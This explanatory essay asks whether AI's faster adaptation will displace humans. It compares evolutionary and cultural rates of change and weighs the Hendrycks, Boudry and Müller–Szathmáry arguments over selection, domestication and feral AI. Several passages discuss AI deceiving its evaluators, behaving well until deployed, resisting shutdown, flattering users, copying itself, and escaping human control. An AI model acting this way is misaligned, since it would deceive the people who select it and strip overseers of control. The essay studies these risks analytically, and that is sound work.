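# Does faster adaptation by AI imply that humans will be displaced?

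## What adaptation speed and displacement mean, and how large the speed gap is

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems change from one version to the next within months. Human laws, professions and customs take years or decades to change, and human genes take millennia to change much. Some authors infer from this difference that AI systems will displace humans, much as a fast-evolving species might crowd out a slow one. Samuel Butler wrote about machines in these terms as early as 1863, in "Darwin among the Machines". The question is whether the side that adapts more slowly has to lose.

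In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) put an AI generation, meaning one cycle of training and deploying a model, at three months to a year, and a human generation at 25 to 30 years. By these figures, 25 to 120 AI generations pass in one human generation. The low end assumes yearly cycles and a 25-year human generation, and the high end assumes three-month cycles and a 30-year human generation.

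Those figures measure the number of cycles, not how much changes in each cycle or whether humans lose anything from the change. The everyday words "faster" and "displace" make it easy to confuse these three things.

### What "faster" can mean

Adaptation speed here means how fast a population's traits move toward what its environment rewards, per year or per generation. It is hard to observe, so people tend to infer it from something easier to count.

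Generation time, the gap between parent and offspring, is the easiest measure of adaptation speed. A shorter gap gives a population more chances per year to change, but a population that already suits a stable environment can stay much the same for thousands of generations.

Population growth is also different, because a population can grow rapidly without any change in its traits. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If all the agents ran on the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves), the population grew from zero to roughly 10,000 without evolving.

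Adaptation speed can also mean the speed of trait change, or how far the average value of a heritable trait moves in a given time. Evolutionary biologists usually measure this speed, and it can be low even where one would expect it to be high, as in human technology. The anthropologist Charles Perreault points out in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012) that Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

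Finally, an individual can learn within its own lifetime. A bookkeeper who masters new software in a month has adapted far faster than genetic evolution could, but her children won't have the skill unless somebody teaches them. When learners do pass on what they have acquired, traits begin to change across generations through learning. The companion paper *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) calls this Lamarckian evolution. It distinguishes this from Darwinian evolution, in which each individual keeps the behavior it inherited, and from what it calls agent-directed evolution, in which an AI system produces several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best.

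The same paper gives two measures that fit adaptation speed better than a count of generations. Adaptation time is the number of generations a population needs, after the environment changes, to bring its growth within a set margin of the best attainable. The adaptation rate is the long-run exponential rate at which the remaining shortfall shrinks. Both measure speed toward the best attainable growth, so speed toward any other target is a different quantity. In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI system that grades its own variants with a faulty test will reach the wrong behavior sooner the more it searches.

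Humans therefore have no single speed of adaptation to compare with AI's. Their generations are long and their genes change slowly, but they learn quickly and teach each other.

### What "displacement" can mean

Displacement here means that humans lose numbers, resources, economic roles or control to AI systems. At least five quite different outcomes fit that description.

The most drastic form of displacement is extinction. A much milder form is a decline in the human share of the combined population of humans and AIs, without a fall in the number of humans. If 8 billion people lived alongside 1 billion AI instances, and the instances multiplied to 80 billion, the human share would fall from 89% to 9%. This share also depends on how AI instances are counted. Lo and Zhao define an instance as a fixed quantity of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. Under this definition,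 a company that doubles the hardware it uses also doubles its AI "population", even if it deploys no additional models.

People can also lose their economic role, meaning that hardly anyone pays for human work any more. This need not make them poor or few, since people can live on dividends, for example. People could also lose control, meaning that they can't stop or reverse the decisions that AI systems make. This could happen even if the population stayed large, comfortable and fully employed, while people without jobs could still keep all their votes and the power to switch off any AI system.

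The last outcome is absorption into a joint system. The standard biological example is the mitochondrion, which supplies most of a cell's usable energy. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria. They now exist in enormous numbers inside the cells of animals, plants and fungi, and cannot live anywhere else. Whether that counts as success or disappearance depends on whether one cares about the number of copies or about independence.

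The distinctions matter because each argument or piece of evidence is usually about only one or two of these outcomes. For example, a theory about competitors for the same food predicts population sizes but doesn't directly address who makes decisions, and wage data don't directly bear on extinction.

### When natural selection applies at all

Comparing AI with a fast-evolving species presupposes that AI evolves in the biologist's sense. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the usual test in 1970. Natural selection occurs in any population that meets three conditions:

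1. Variation: its members differ from one another.
2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in those differences.
3. Differential reproduction: some variants leave more offspring than others.

Genes do not appear in the list, which is why people can apply it to things other than organisms.

Finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major meet all three. Their beaks vary in depth, and chicks tend to have beaks like their parents'. In 1977 a drought left mainly large, hard seeds, and birds with deep beaks survived more often because they could crack them. Peter and Rosemary Grant found that chicks hatched in 1978 had beaks about 4% deeper than those hatched in 1976.

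One AI example is a family of language models. The versions vary because developers train them on different data and by different methods. Each new version inherits something from earlier ones, whether weights, data or training recipe. When a version brings in more revenue and attention, these help fund more computing power, which runs more copies. Lo and Zhao stress that no model has to want copies of itself for this to work. Models whose behavior leads to more copying become more common.

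Heredity is the least secure of the three conditions in the case of AI. Biology fixes how faithfully a finch copies its genes, whereas developers decide how much one model inherits from another. They can duplicate weights exactly, train a new model on an old model's outputs (distillation), or start again with a new design and keep only the data. A series of products with the same brand name is a lineage only to the extent that each inherits relevant traits from earlier ones. Lewontin's conditions can be met whether people or natural forces do the selecting. Dog breeding meets them as fully as a drought does, and most selection among AI models today is closer to dog breeding.

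Human culture also passes the test, because people copy tools, recipes and rules from one another with modifications, and some variants spread. So humans adapt through two systems of inheritance, and we have to ask how fast each one evolves.

### How biologists and archaeologists measure rates

The oldest unit for the speed of evolution is the darwin, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1949. To get a rate in darwins, one takes the average value of a trait at two times and divides the difference of the natural logarithms by the time elapsed:

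rate = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt, with Δt in millions of years

One darwin is a change by a factor of e, about 2.72, over a million years. The measure is logarithmic, so a 1% change counts the same in a mouse as in an elephant.

The paleontologist Philip Gingerich later introduced a second unit, the haldane, which expresses change in standard deviations of the trait per generation. It relates the change to how much the individuals already vary, and it uses the organism's own clock in place of the calendar. For comparisons with culture it has two drawbacks, and Perreault avoided it for both. Archaeological reports often omit standard deviations, and nobody is sure what a generation of culture is. (An AI generation is easier to define, but only because someone has picked a definition.)

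Gingerich also showed in 1983 that measured rates depend heavily on the length of time over which they are measured. The finches' beaks changed by 4% in two years, which is about 19,600 darwins. At that rate, a beak one centimeter deep would grow to roughly 3,300 kilometers in a thousand years. But small seeds became plentiful after heavy rains in 1983, and selection favored smaller beaks again.

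That reversal is one of the two main reasons why rates fall as the interval lengthens. Over a long interval, changes in opposite directions cancel and leave a small net change. The other reason is that bodies have limits, so a trait settles near a value that works and stays there while the time in the denominator keeps growing. A rate measured over one year will therefore look faster than a rate measured over a thousand years, even if the underlying process was the same.

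Perreault's study is the best-known attempt to compare the speed of cultural and biological change while allowing for this effect. He took 503 rates of change in animal bodies from existing collections, including Gingerich's, and compiled 573 cultural rates from archaeological reports. Each cultural rate measures change in a single dimension of something people made or built, such as the length of stone points, the thickness of pots, the bore of clay pipe stems or the size of longhouses. Without correction, the cultural rates averaged 4,709 darwins and the animal rates 3,187. The fastest rate, 614,969 darwins, came from iron and steel projectile points in Saskatchewan.

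He then plotted the logarithm of each rate against the logarithm of its time interval and fitted a line for each group, adjusting for the fact that some studies contributed many more rates than others. Reading both lines at the same interval gives a fair comparison.

| Interval | Animal bodies | Human artifacts | Artifacts relative to animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About one month | 76,104 darwins (1% change) | 76,104 darwins (1% change) | 1 |
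| One year | 14,707 darwins (1.4% change) | 21,989 darwins (2.2% change) | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 61 darwins (6% change) | 349 darwins (42% change) | 5.7 |

Measured over one year, cultural change is only 50% faster than biological change. The gap widens over longer intervals because each tenfold increase in the interval divides the cultural rate by about four and the biological rate by about six. Artifacts drift further from their original forms than animal bodies, which keep reverting toward theirs. When Perreault excluded the fossils and kept only the 283 rates from recent animal populations, the difference grew.

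He also recalculated the rates per generation, using 20 years for humans, and found that culture then changed faster at every interval. Researchers later disagreed about whether to measure rates per year or per generation. Armand Leroi, whose team compared cultural and animal rates without data on modern gadgets, told Inside Science that computers would "almost certainly" prove to evolve very fast compared with organic traits. Perreault objected in the same article that the team's animals had generations of about a year, and argued that the relevant comparison is with a species that breeds as slowly as humans do. Both measures are legitimate. Rates per year matter when two populations face the same event, such as a change of climate, and must adapt in time. Rates per generation show how much culture adds for a long-lived species.

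The data in the table have several limits. Perreault accepted only series from places where the population seemed continuous, because a very sudden change in artifacts looks the same in the ground as one people replacing another. This probably removed the fastest cultural changes. Some of the change in animals over short intervals may come from individual bodies responding to food or temperature, with no change in genes, which would make biological evolution look faster than it is. Both errors narrow the measured gap over short intervals. Perreault also doubted how far the results apply to norms and political institutions, which would have to change for human societies to adapt to AI. A darwin measures any change, useful or not. Pipe stems can get narrower through fashion alone, so the table shows rates of change, not strictly rates of adaptation.

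### The pace of AI, and of one institution responding to it

Nobody has a data set like Perreault's for AI. The range of 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation is calculated from typical release schedules, which don't show how much AI improves each year. The most detailed attempt so far to measure that improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let METR's researchers examine internal data for eleven weeks and interview about fifteen employees.

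METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests on an index of scores on benchmarks, which are standardized tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

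METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, and it guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of it. Outsiders cannot check that guess properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Humans were still essential to the process. The Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's judgment that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Some acceleration seems well supported, and a doubling is the best single guess. But yearly improvement could double without AI generations becoming half as long, because a developer could keep the same release schedule and improve its AI more in each cycle.

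Human institutions can change without waiting for a new generation of humans, and theoretical computer science offers an example. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, meets once a year and received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. AI tools then made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who do not understand the problem. By 5 August 2026, the computer scientist Uriel Feige was circulating a reform proposal, *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026). His reason was that works done almost entirely by AI and as good as papers at major conferences were becoming more frequent.

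STOC's committee of 99 researchers debated the matter and voted for new rules for 2027. Under the rules, described in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, each author may submit at most five papers, and authors must put their names on them and agree to public posting. Each paper also needs a video in which an author explains the work. The committee thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without limits. STOC's public list for the 2 November 2026 deadline has 1,665 papers, slightly above that range even with the limits.

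So this institution rewrote its rules within one yearly cycle, the time in which AI developers complete one to four of theirs. That is a small gap compared with 25 to 120. But the committee itself calls the new policies experiments, and it can't see how well they worked and try again until after it sends out decisions on 1 February 2027 and holds the conference in June. A small body of experts with authority over its own procedures can also adapt about as quickly as any human institution, since a legislature or a school system has more people to persuade.

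### Why capability gains and evolutionary rates do not share a unit

Some of these figures can be converted to a common scale, but the result is not necessarily a good measure of how much faster AI is. METR also tracks the length of the coding tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time of this length at about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. Under the formula for darwins, that is a rate of 2.4 million darwins, over a hundred times Perreault's one-year figure for artifacts.

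The number means very little, because the same year of progress gives a completely different rate depending on whether one measures task length or an index of benchmark scores. A rate in darwins requires a quantity with a natural zero, which task length has but a benchmark index generally does not. METR's "twice as fast" avoids this problem only because it compares Anthropic with its own past, so it includes no comparison with anything human.

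An evolutionary rate also tracks the average of a whole population, including members that have not changed, while capability trends usually track the best models, which may be a small part of what people actually use. More importantly, a benchmark score does not measure fitness, the expected number of copies a variant leaves. A model can top every test but run on few machines because it costs too much, while a weaker, cheaper one spreads. Selection would then favor the cheaper model, and benchmarks would not show the resulting change in the AI population's traits. The scores themselves are also becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR state in the full title of their capability update that AI capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

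The AI rates also come from short intervals. METR's acceleration covers about a year, and the doubling time of 3.5 months is based on two years of models. Biological and cultural rates over such short spans are much higher than the rates that the same lineages sustain over centuries. Today's language models have not existed long enough to tell whether AI progress will slow down in the same way as the interval lengthens.

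## The argument that faster adaptation displaces humans, and the dispute over who selects AI

A difference in how fast two groups adapt, however large, does not by itself displace the slower one. Bacteria in the human gut can go through several generations in a day, and this difference in speed does not harm their hosts. An argument from speed to displacement needs further premises, and writers who have made the argument since 1863 have supplied different ones.

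### From Butler to Hawking

Samuel Butler wrote "Darwin among the Machines" for a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, four years after *On the Origin of Species* came out. He thought machines were advancing far faster than animals and plants, and he expected them to take control without the human population shrinking. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, quotes his prediction that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler thought people would probably be better off that way, but he still wanted every machine destroyed. Boudry and Friederich note that many early predictions of this kind treated evolution as a climb toward ever greater perfection, with machines as the next step. Biologists have since dropped that view, and later versions of the argument don't need it.

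In "Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution" (1991), the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin predicted that within fifty to a hundred years humans would design organisms that reproduce and evolve away from their original form. Conscious choice would partly control how these organisms reproduced, so they could pass on improvements they had acquired and would evolve extremely fast. Farmer and Belin thought artificial life could be a disaster or humanity's most beautiful creation, depending on what people did beforehand, and did not conclude that humans must lose.

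In *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that species almost never survive a meeting with a superior competitor. He gave the example of North and South America joining, after which northern placental mammals supposedly eliminated nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years (paleontologists now give a more complicated account). He described how robots might do the same to humans in a completely free market, where robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. This could happen even if the robots were not hostile and did not evolve quickly, as long as they could outbid people. Moravec thought governments could prevent it, at least for a while, by taxing what the robots produce and supporting everybody on the proceeds.

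Stephen Hawking's version of the argument depends most directly on speed. He told the BBC in December 2014 that a full artificial intelligence would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not compete. This comparison leaves out culture, through which humans also adapt.

### The argument in four premises

The two fullest statements are recent. One is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The other is *Evolvable AI*, by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels is an AI researcher. Put together, the argument from Butler to Müller needs four premises:

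1. **AI adapts faster than humans.** Butler, Farmer and Belin, Hawking, Hendrycks, and Müller and colleagues all hold this in some form. Moravec only needs robots to be better competitors.
2. **AI and humans compete for the same limited things.** Moravec names matter, energy and space. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, gives his team's version: an efficient self-replicator will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. Hendrycks has mostly work and influence in mind.
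3. **Selection, and not human choice, decides which AI systems spread.** Hendrycks thinks market competition already makes this largely true. Müller and colleagues think it would become true if humans lost control of AI reproduction.
4. **Humans cannot compensate for being slower.** Hawking said so without qualification. Most of the others name something that might help: taxes on robots (Moravec), cooperation between countries (Hendrycks), central control of AI reproduction (Müller and colleagues).

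If all four premises hold, humans decline in number or lose resources, economic roles or control, depending on what the competition is about. The premise about selection has drawn most of the criticism since 2023, with good reason. If humans choose which AI systems spread, faster adaptation only gives those humans what they want sooner.

### Hendrycks's case that selection favors selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet Lewontin's three conditions even when developers train each model from scratch, because developers reuse the designs and training environments that worked before. He says several traits help an agent spread. One is being useful, or merely seeming useful, because people can only reward what they can see. Another is being hard to switch off. A company will shut down a stand-alone program more readily than one that runs half its operations, so the programs a company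 relies on more are more likely to last. Agents with looser rules also have an advantage. An agent ordered not to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught breaking it, so the second agent does better on the few occasions when the difference matters.

Such agents can spread even if nobody wants them. A firm that checks its AI's work for months and finds nothing to correct will stop checking to save money, and rivals that keep checking will fall behind. Hendrycks imagines a harsher choice for governments, in which leaders at war see a 10% chance of losing control of their autonomous weapons and a 100% chance of defeat without them. The leaders may rationally take the risk, and their enemies can reason the same way.

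In Hendrycks's account, speed matters because it increases the number of generations. He suggests that AI could go through several generations in a few minutes and millions or billions in a human lifetime. At the present pace of one generation every three months to a year, an 80-year life spans only 80 to 320 generations, so his figures assume AI systems that rewrite themselves without waiting for developers to run a new training cycle. Even then, more generations only bring the favored traits sooner and don't determine which traits selection favors.

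Natural selection has also produced a good deal of cooperation, so Hendrycks has to explain why it wouldn't produce cooperation between AI and humans. Animals that can repay favors often help each other, but very advanced AI would gain little from human favors, and he notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Relatives help each other because they share genes, but AI systems would have far more in common with one another than with any human. Groups of cooperators can beat groups of cheats, but a group of only AIs might also beat one that includes humans. Hendrycks also considers whether smarter AIs would be more moral. That would protect people only if moral truths existed, reason could discover them, they were good for humans, and AIs acted on them.

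The point about favors applies only to AI that no longer needs people, as Hendrycks accepts. Today's systems depend on humans for chips, electricity and customers.

His use of "selfish" is also much broader than the ordinary meaning. It covers behavior that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends anything. An AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless is selfish in this sense even if it has no concept of humans. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also applies the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs. It is hardly surprising that selfish AIs spread under so broad a definition. The harm to humans is the alarming part, and a system can cause that harm without any selfish drive. The title of a 2026 paper, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary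 AI is dangerous*, suggests a similar view.

### The reply from domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. The wide meaning covers any process that meets those conditions, including both dog breeding and selection by drought. The narrow meaning covers only blind selection, in which nobody is choosing, and this is the kind that produces the tendency toward selfishness. Showing that AI evolves in the wide sense therefore does not show that it will tend toward selfishness.

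They describe the difference using the "Darwinian space" that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009 for classifying evolving populations. Its dimensions include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A population can be a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution or a marginal one. Slime molds are marginal because they have no clear division between reproductive cells and the rest of the body.

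Boudry and Friederich think AI, too, is a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. Companies borrow from each other and publish open models, so traits cross between lineages. Engineers make large leaps by design, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. Above all, somebody with foresight does the selecting. The exchange of traits between lineages is not very reassuring, though, because bacteria also pick up genes from unrelated lineages, which is one way they become resistant to antibiotics. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* makes this comparison and says an AI system could work out which abilities it needs in order to replicate and then find code that supplies them, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

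The argument from foresight is better. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, the opposite of selfish, by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI has so far been domesticated in this sense. Developers decide which models to build, release and retire, and they can be expected to weed out the deceitful and domineering ones. GPT-5 did not come about because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with them but argues that the danger lies in the opposite trait, because selection for pleasing users produces flattery, and a flattering chatbot can confirm a person's delusions.

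The two philosophers acknowledge that domestication in this sense doesn't make AI safe. An army that selected AI for lethality would be breeding it, as people bred dogs to fight.

Commercial breeders may also end up with products that none of them would have chosen. Boudry and Friederich respond with historical examples. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because an airline that neglects safety loses passengers. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. Hendrycks uses aviation too, but to argue for regulation. Deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years under an agency that has to approve new aircraft, and accidents prompted many of its rules. Airlines are an easy example because the customer sits in the plane. Someone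 who buys a cheap, risky AI agent can leave most of the risk to strangers, in which case customers' preferences do much less for safety. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft, since it has so many uses and its inner workings are opaque.

Deception is a harder objection for them to answer, because a system that understood how developers select could behave well until it was in use. They reply that a system must already be selfish to have a reason for deceiving, so the argument is circular. Selfishness would also have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

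The charge of circularity seems hasty. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows with a formal model that selection will increase both ability and deception if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's reproductive success beyond what its real ability provides. This can begin without a selfish motive, as long as a system tends to give answers that look better than they are. Whether that tendency grows depends on how often evaluators catch it, which neither side has settled.

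Boudry and Friederich add that superintelligent AI would probably plan its own evolution, so blind selection would matter even less than it does now. They may well be right, but humans would have lost the power to select in either case. Their paper argues against the claim that AI will evolve to be selfish, not against displacement in general, and they agree with Hendrycks that feral AI could gravely endanger human societies.

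### The 2026 exchange over breeders

Müller and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in different terms. In a "breeder" scenario, humans set the criteria of fitness and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, which includes feral AI, selection arises in an open environment without human control. One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, such digital worlds have produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and arms races, all safely confined to the computers that run them.

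The three scientists believe that AI research is gradually moving from breeding toward the ecosystem scenario. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry objects that humans chose the tests. Agents are picked for modification mostly according to how well they fix software bugs and solve programming problems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine is still a breeding program, though an unusually automated one. A version of his essay for a wider audience appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

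A deeper disagreement is over which traits people select for. Farmers selected cows for milk and corn for bigger ears, and neither trait helps the cow or the corn get away from the farmer. Developers select AI for cognitive ability. In a passage Boudry quotes, the three scientists warn that this means "closing the very gap that enables human control". The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research also reports their point that any imperfect barrier to reproduction selects most strongly for whatever gets around it, just as pesticides breed resistant pests.

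Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for strength for decades, and they now far outclass every grandmaster without having become any harder to control. In Boudry's view, a desire for dominance doesn't come with ability. Somebody has to program it, or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it. Chess does show that a system can become far more capable without becoming harder to control, but a chess program can only choose moves. Developers want agents that write code, use the internet and persuade people, and an AI system would need those same skills to escape. Boudry is right to distinguish being able to escape from being disposed to, but once a system is able to escape, its developers must rely entirely on its not being disposed to.

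Müller and colleagues also question whether AI has a breeder. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, and then a platform may select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, as it was with medieval crops and dogs. Thousands of people made their own choices without a central program, often without much thought, and dogs diverged into many breeds instead of converging on a domineering one. If companies breed AI to be addictive, or criminals breed it for attacks, he blames human intentions, as with cigarettes.

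This argument shows that decentralized selection need not be blind, but it does much less to show that AI won't displace humans. Decentralized selection makes it unlikely that all AI systems will turn out alike, but it also gives more people the chance to produce a line that copies itself, and one such line might be enough to cause serious trouble. A careless developer's mistake could also spread more easily than a careless dog breeder's, because anyone can duplicate a file. Domestication has often reversed even in slow-breeding organisms. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that became feral, notes how much this has frustrated people at times, but also that domestication can leave organisms less fit for life in the wild.

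Boudry finds it plausible that some AI will go feral one day, by accident or because somebody releases it. He expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AIs hunting the feral ones. He points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He allows one exception, the large mammals that human hunters wiped out, but argues that those animals had no clever allies, whereas humans would have domesticated AI on their side. This argument depends heavily on the domesticated systems staying loyal.

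Boudry condensed the essay into a commentary for PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral", in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be very dangerous but said his opponents overstated how near it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders can judge complex AI only by its behavior, and that such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They added that deception gives AI leverage over people, whether it comes from evolution or from training, and that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, which isn't evolution but could make it possible. They argued that when the possible harms include the collapse of society, regulators should act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

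Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, was not persuaded. He argues that precaution can also do harm, and blames exaggerated fear of nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. He also points out that dog breeders judged animals by outward traits for millennia without knowing any genetics. Those breeders, however, were not looking for a failure that might occur once in a million uses and do enormous harm. Boudry also denies that language models deceive in the biologist's sense. A moth's false markings help its genes spread by fooling predators, but he says a deployed model's propagation doesn't depend on fooling anyone.

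This last claim is hard to reconcile with Boudry's own account of domestication. If developers build on the models that please them, a model's influence on its successors does depend on how it behaves, and it could increase that influence by fooling the people who judge it. Boudry makes a stronger argument in the earlier essay, where he says that developers retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception does a model more harm than good. But this argument applies only to deception that developers detect.

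The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, and the remaining dispute is largely about how close feral AI is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposed a way to assess this. Regulators would check whether a system can create new instances by itself, whether changes to its prompts, memory or code persist, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and how much access the system has to the outside world. Developers of high-impact agents would also keep records of each agent's descent.

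*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* sets a much higher bar, arguing that computers cannot succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human intervention and keep getting better at it. Taken literally, this includes making chips and generating power. That may be the right standard for AI that outlives humanity, but people could lose their jobs or their say in government long before any AI system met it.

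### Gradual disempowerment: breeders who cannot afford to choose

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors describe how that might happen in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). In their account, humans can lose control even if no AI goes feral or tries to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep people reasonably content.

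Companies and governments serve people partly because they need human workers, and AI that can do the work removes that reason. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage over one that doesn't, and a government can gain on its rivals in the same way. As wages shrink, consumers have less money to influence what companies make. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens' goodwill, somewhat like a state that lives on oil. Losses in one area also weaken people in the others, because wealth influences laws and culture, which in turn influence who gets wealth. Kulveit and his co-authors think people could permanently lose control and possibly, in the end, lose what they need to live.

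The domestication reply doesn't answer this argument, because humans might select every AI system and still have little real choice. Anyone who picks the slower and safer system loses ground to somebody who does not. Hendrycks had made a similar point in an appendix, arguing that people who are nominally in charge mostly select whatever keeps them competitive, so that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". His claim goes too far as a prediction about AI's character, since customers reward different traits from those that help an animal reproduce. It is more convincing about who is in control, because a breeder who must match every rival's choice has little control over the outcome.

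Sometimes, however, competitors agree to restrain themselves, or a government restrains them all. Most countries ban child labor, although some companies would profit from it. People without jobs would also keep their votes, and Kulveit's argument depends on those votes losing their force once the voters are no longer useful. Retired people are some evidence against this, because politicians seek their votes even though they do no paid work. But they live in countries that still depend on younger people's work, so they don't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

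Adaptation speed matters because legislators have to notice that people are losing influence and respond before those people have lost too much of it. If AI takes over an occupation in two years instead of twenty, the takeover may be complete before the next election.

### Cowen's demand for a formal model

These arguments are all verbal, so even if each step is plausible, they don't show how strong competition must be to overwhelm people's preferences, or how much deception a breeder can miss before losing control. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this complaint in April 2023 in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, on the blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and asked why Hendrycks, who gave a probability of doom above 80%, had not built one.

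One of the two assumptions Cowen wanted any such model to include is that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. How ruthless AI becomes would then depend partly on how much ruthlessness people want in those who work for them. Cowen does not look for it in his research assistants.

The other assumption is that people can use contracts. Economists have long studied how an employer, the "principal", can get good work from an "agent" whose effort is hard to observe. The usual solution is to tie pay to results. If the agent is indifferent to risk, it will accept pay that depends entirely on results, and the employer may get the best outcome possible. An agent that dislikes risk needs some guaranteed pay and will then shirk somewhat. Cowen noted that if AIs shirked altogether, people might stop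 investing in them, which is itself a form of selection.

Contracts work only if the AI responds to a reward that humans can give or withhold, and if humans can tell good results from bad. Hendrycks doubts that either condition would hold for very advanced AI. The assumption about pleasing people is also less reassuring than it sounds, because in Harris's model, published three years after Cowen's post, selection favors deceiving humans whenever that benefits the AI, even though humans decide which AIs receive resources.

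## Ecological theory: when a fast competitor excludes a slow one

Ecologists have had formal models of competition, of roughly the kind Cowen asked for, since the 1920s. The models describe organisms that need the same limited food or space, so competition between the two populations is a premise. Given that premise, how much the faster population gains from its speed depends heavily on how far the two populations' needs overlap.

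### Gause's tubes and Hardin's principle

In the early 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause kept two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in small glass tubes and gave them a fixed ration of bacteria in fresh liquid every day. *The Struggle for Existence* reports the results for the smaller of two rations. When each species was grown alone, *P. aurelia* reached a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* reached 64. *P. aurelia* also multiplied faster, with a growth coefficient of 1.12, compared with 0.79 for *P. caudatum*. When the two shared a tube, both increased for about five days, until they were eating the whole ration. After that *P. aurelia* kept increasing and *P. caudatum* eventually disappeared.

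*P. caudatum* did survive alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* explains that the two coexisted because *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast while *P. caudatum* fed mainly on floating bacteria.

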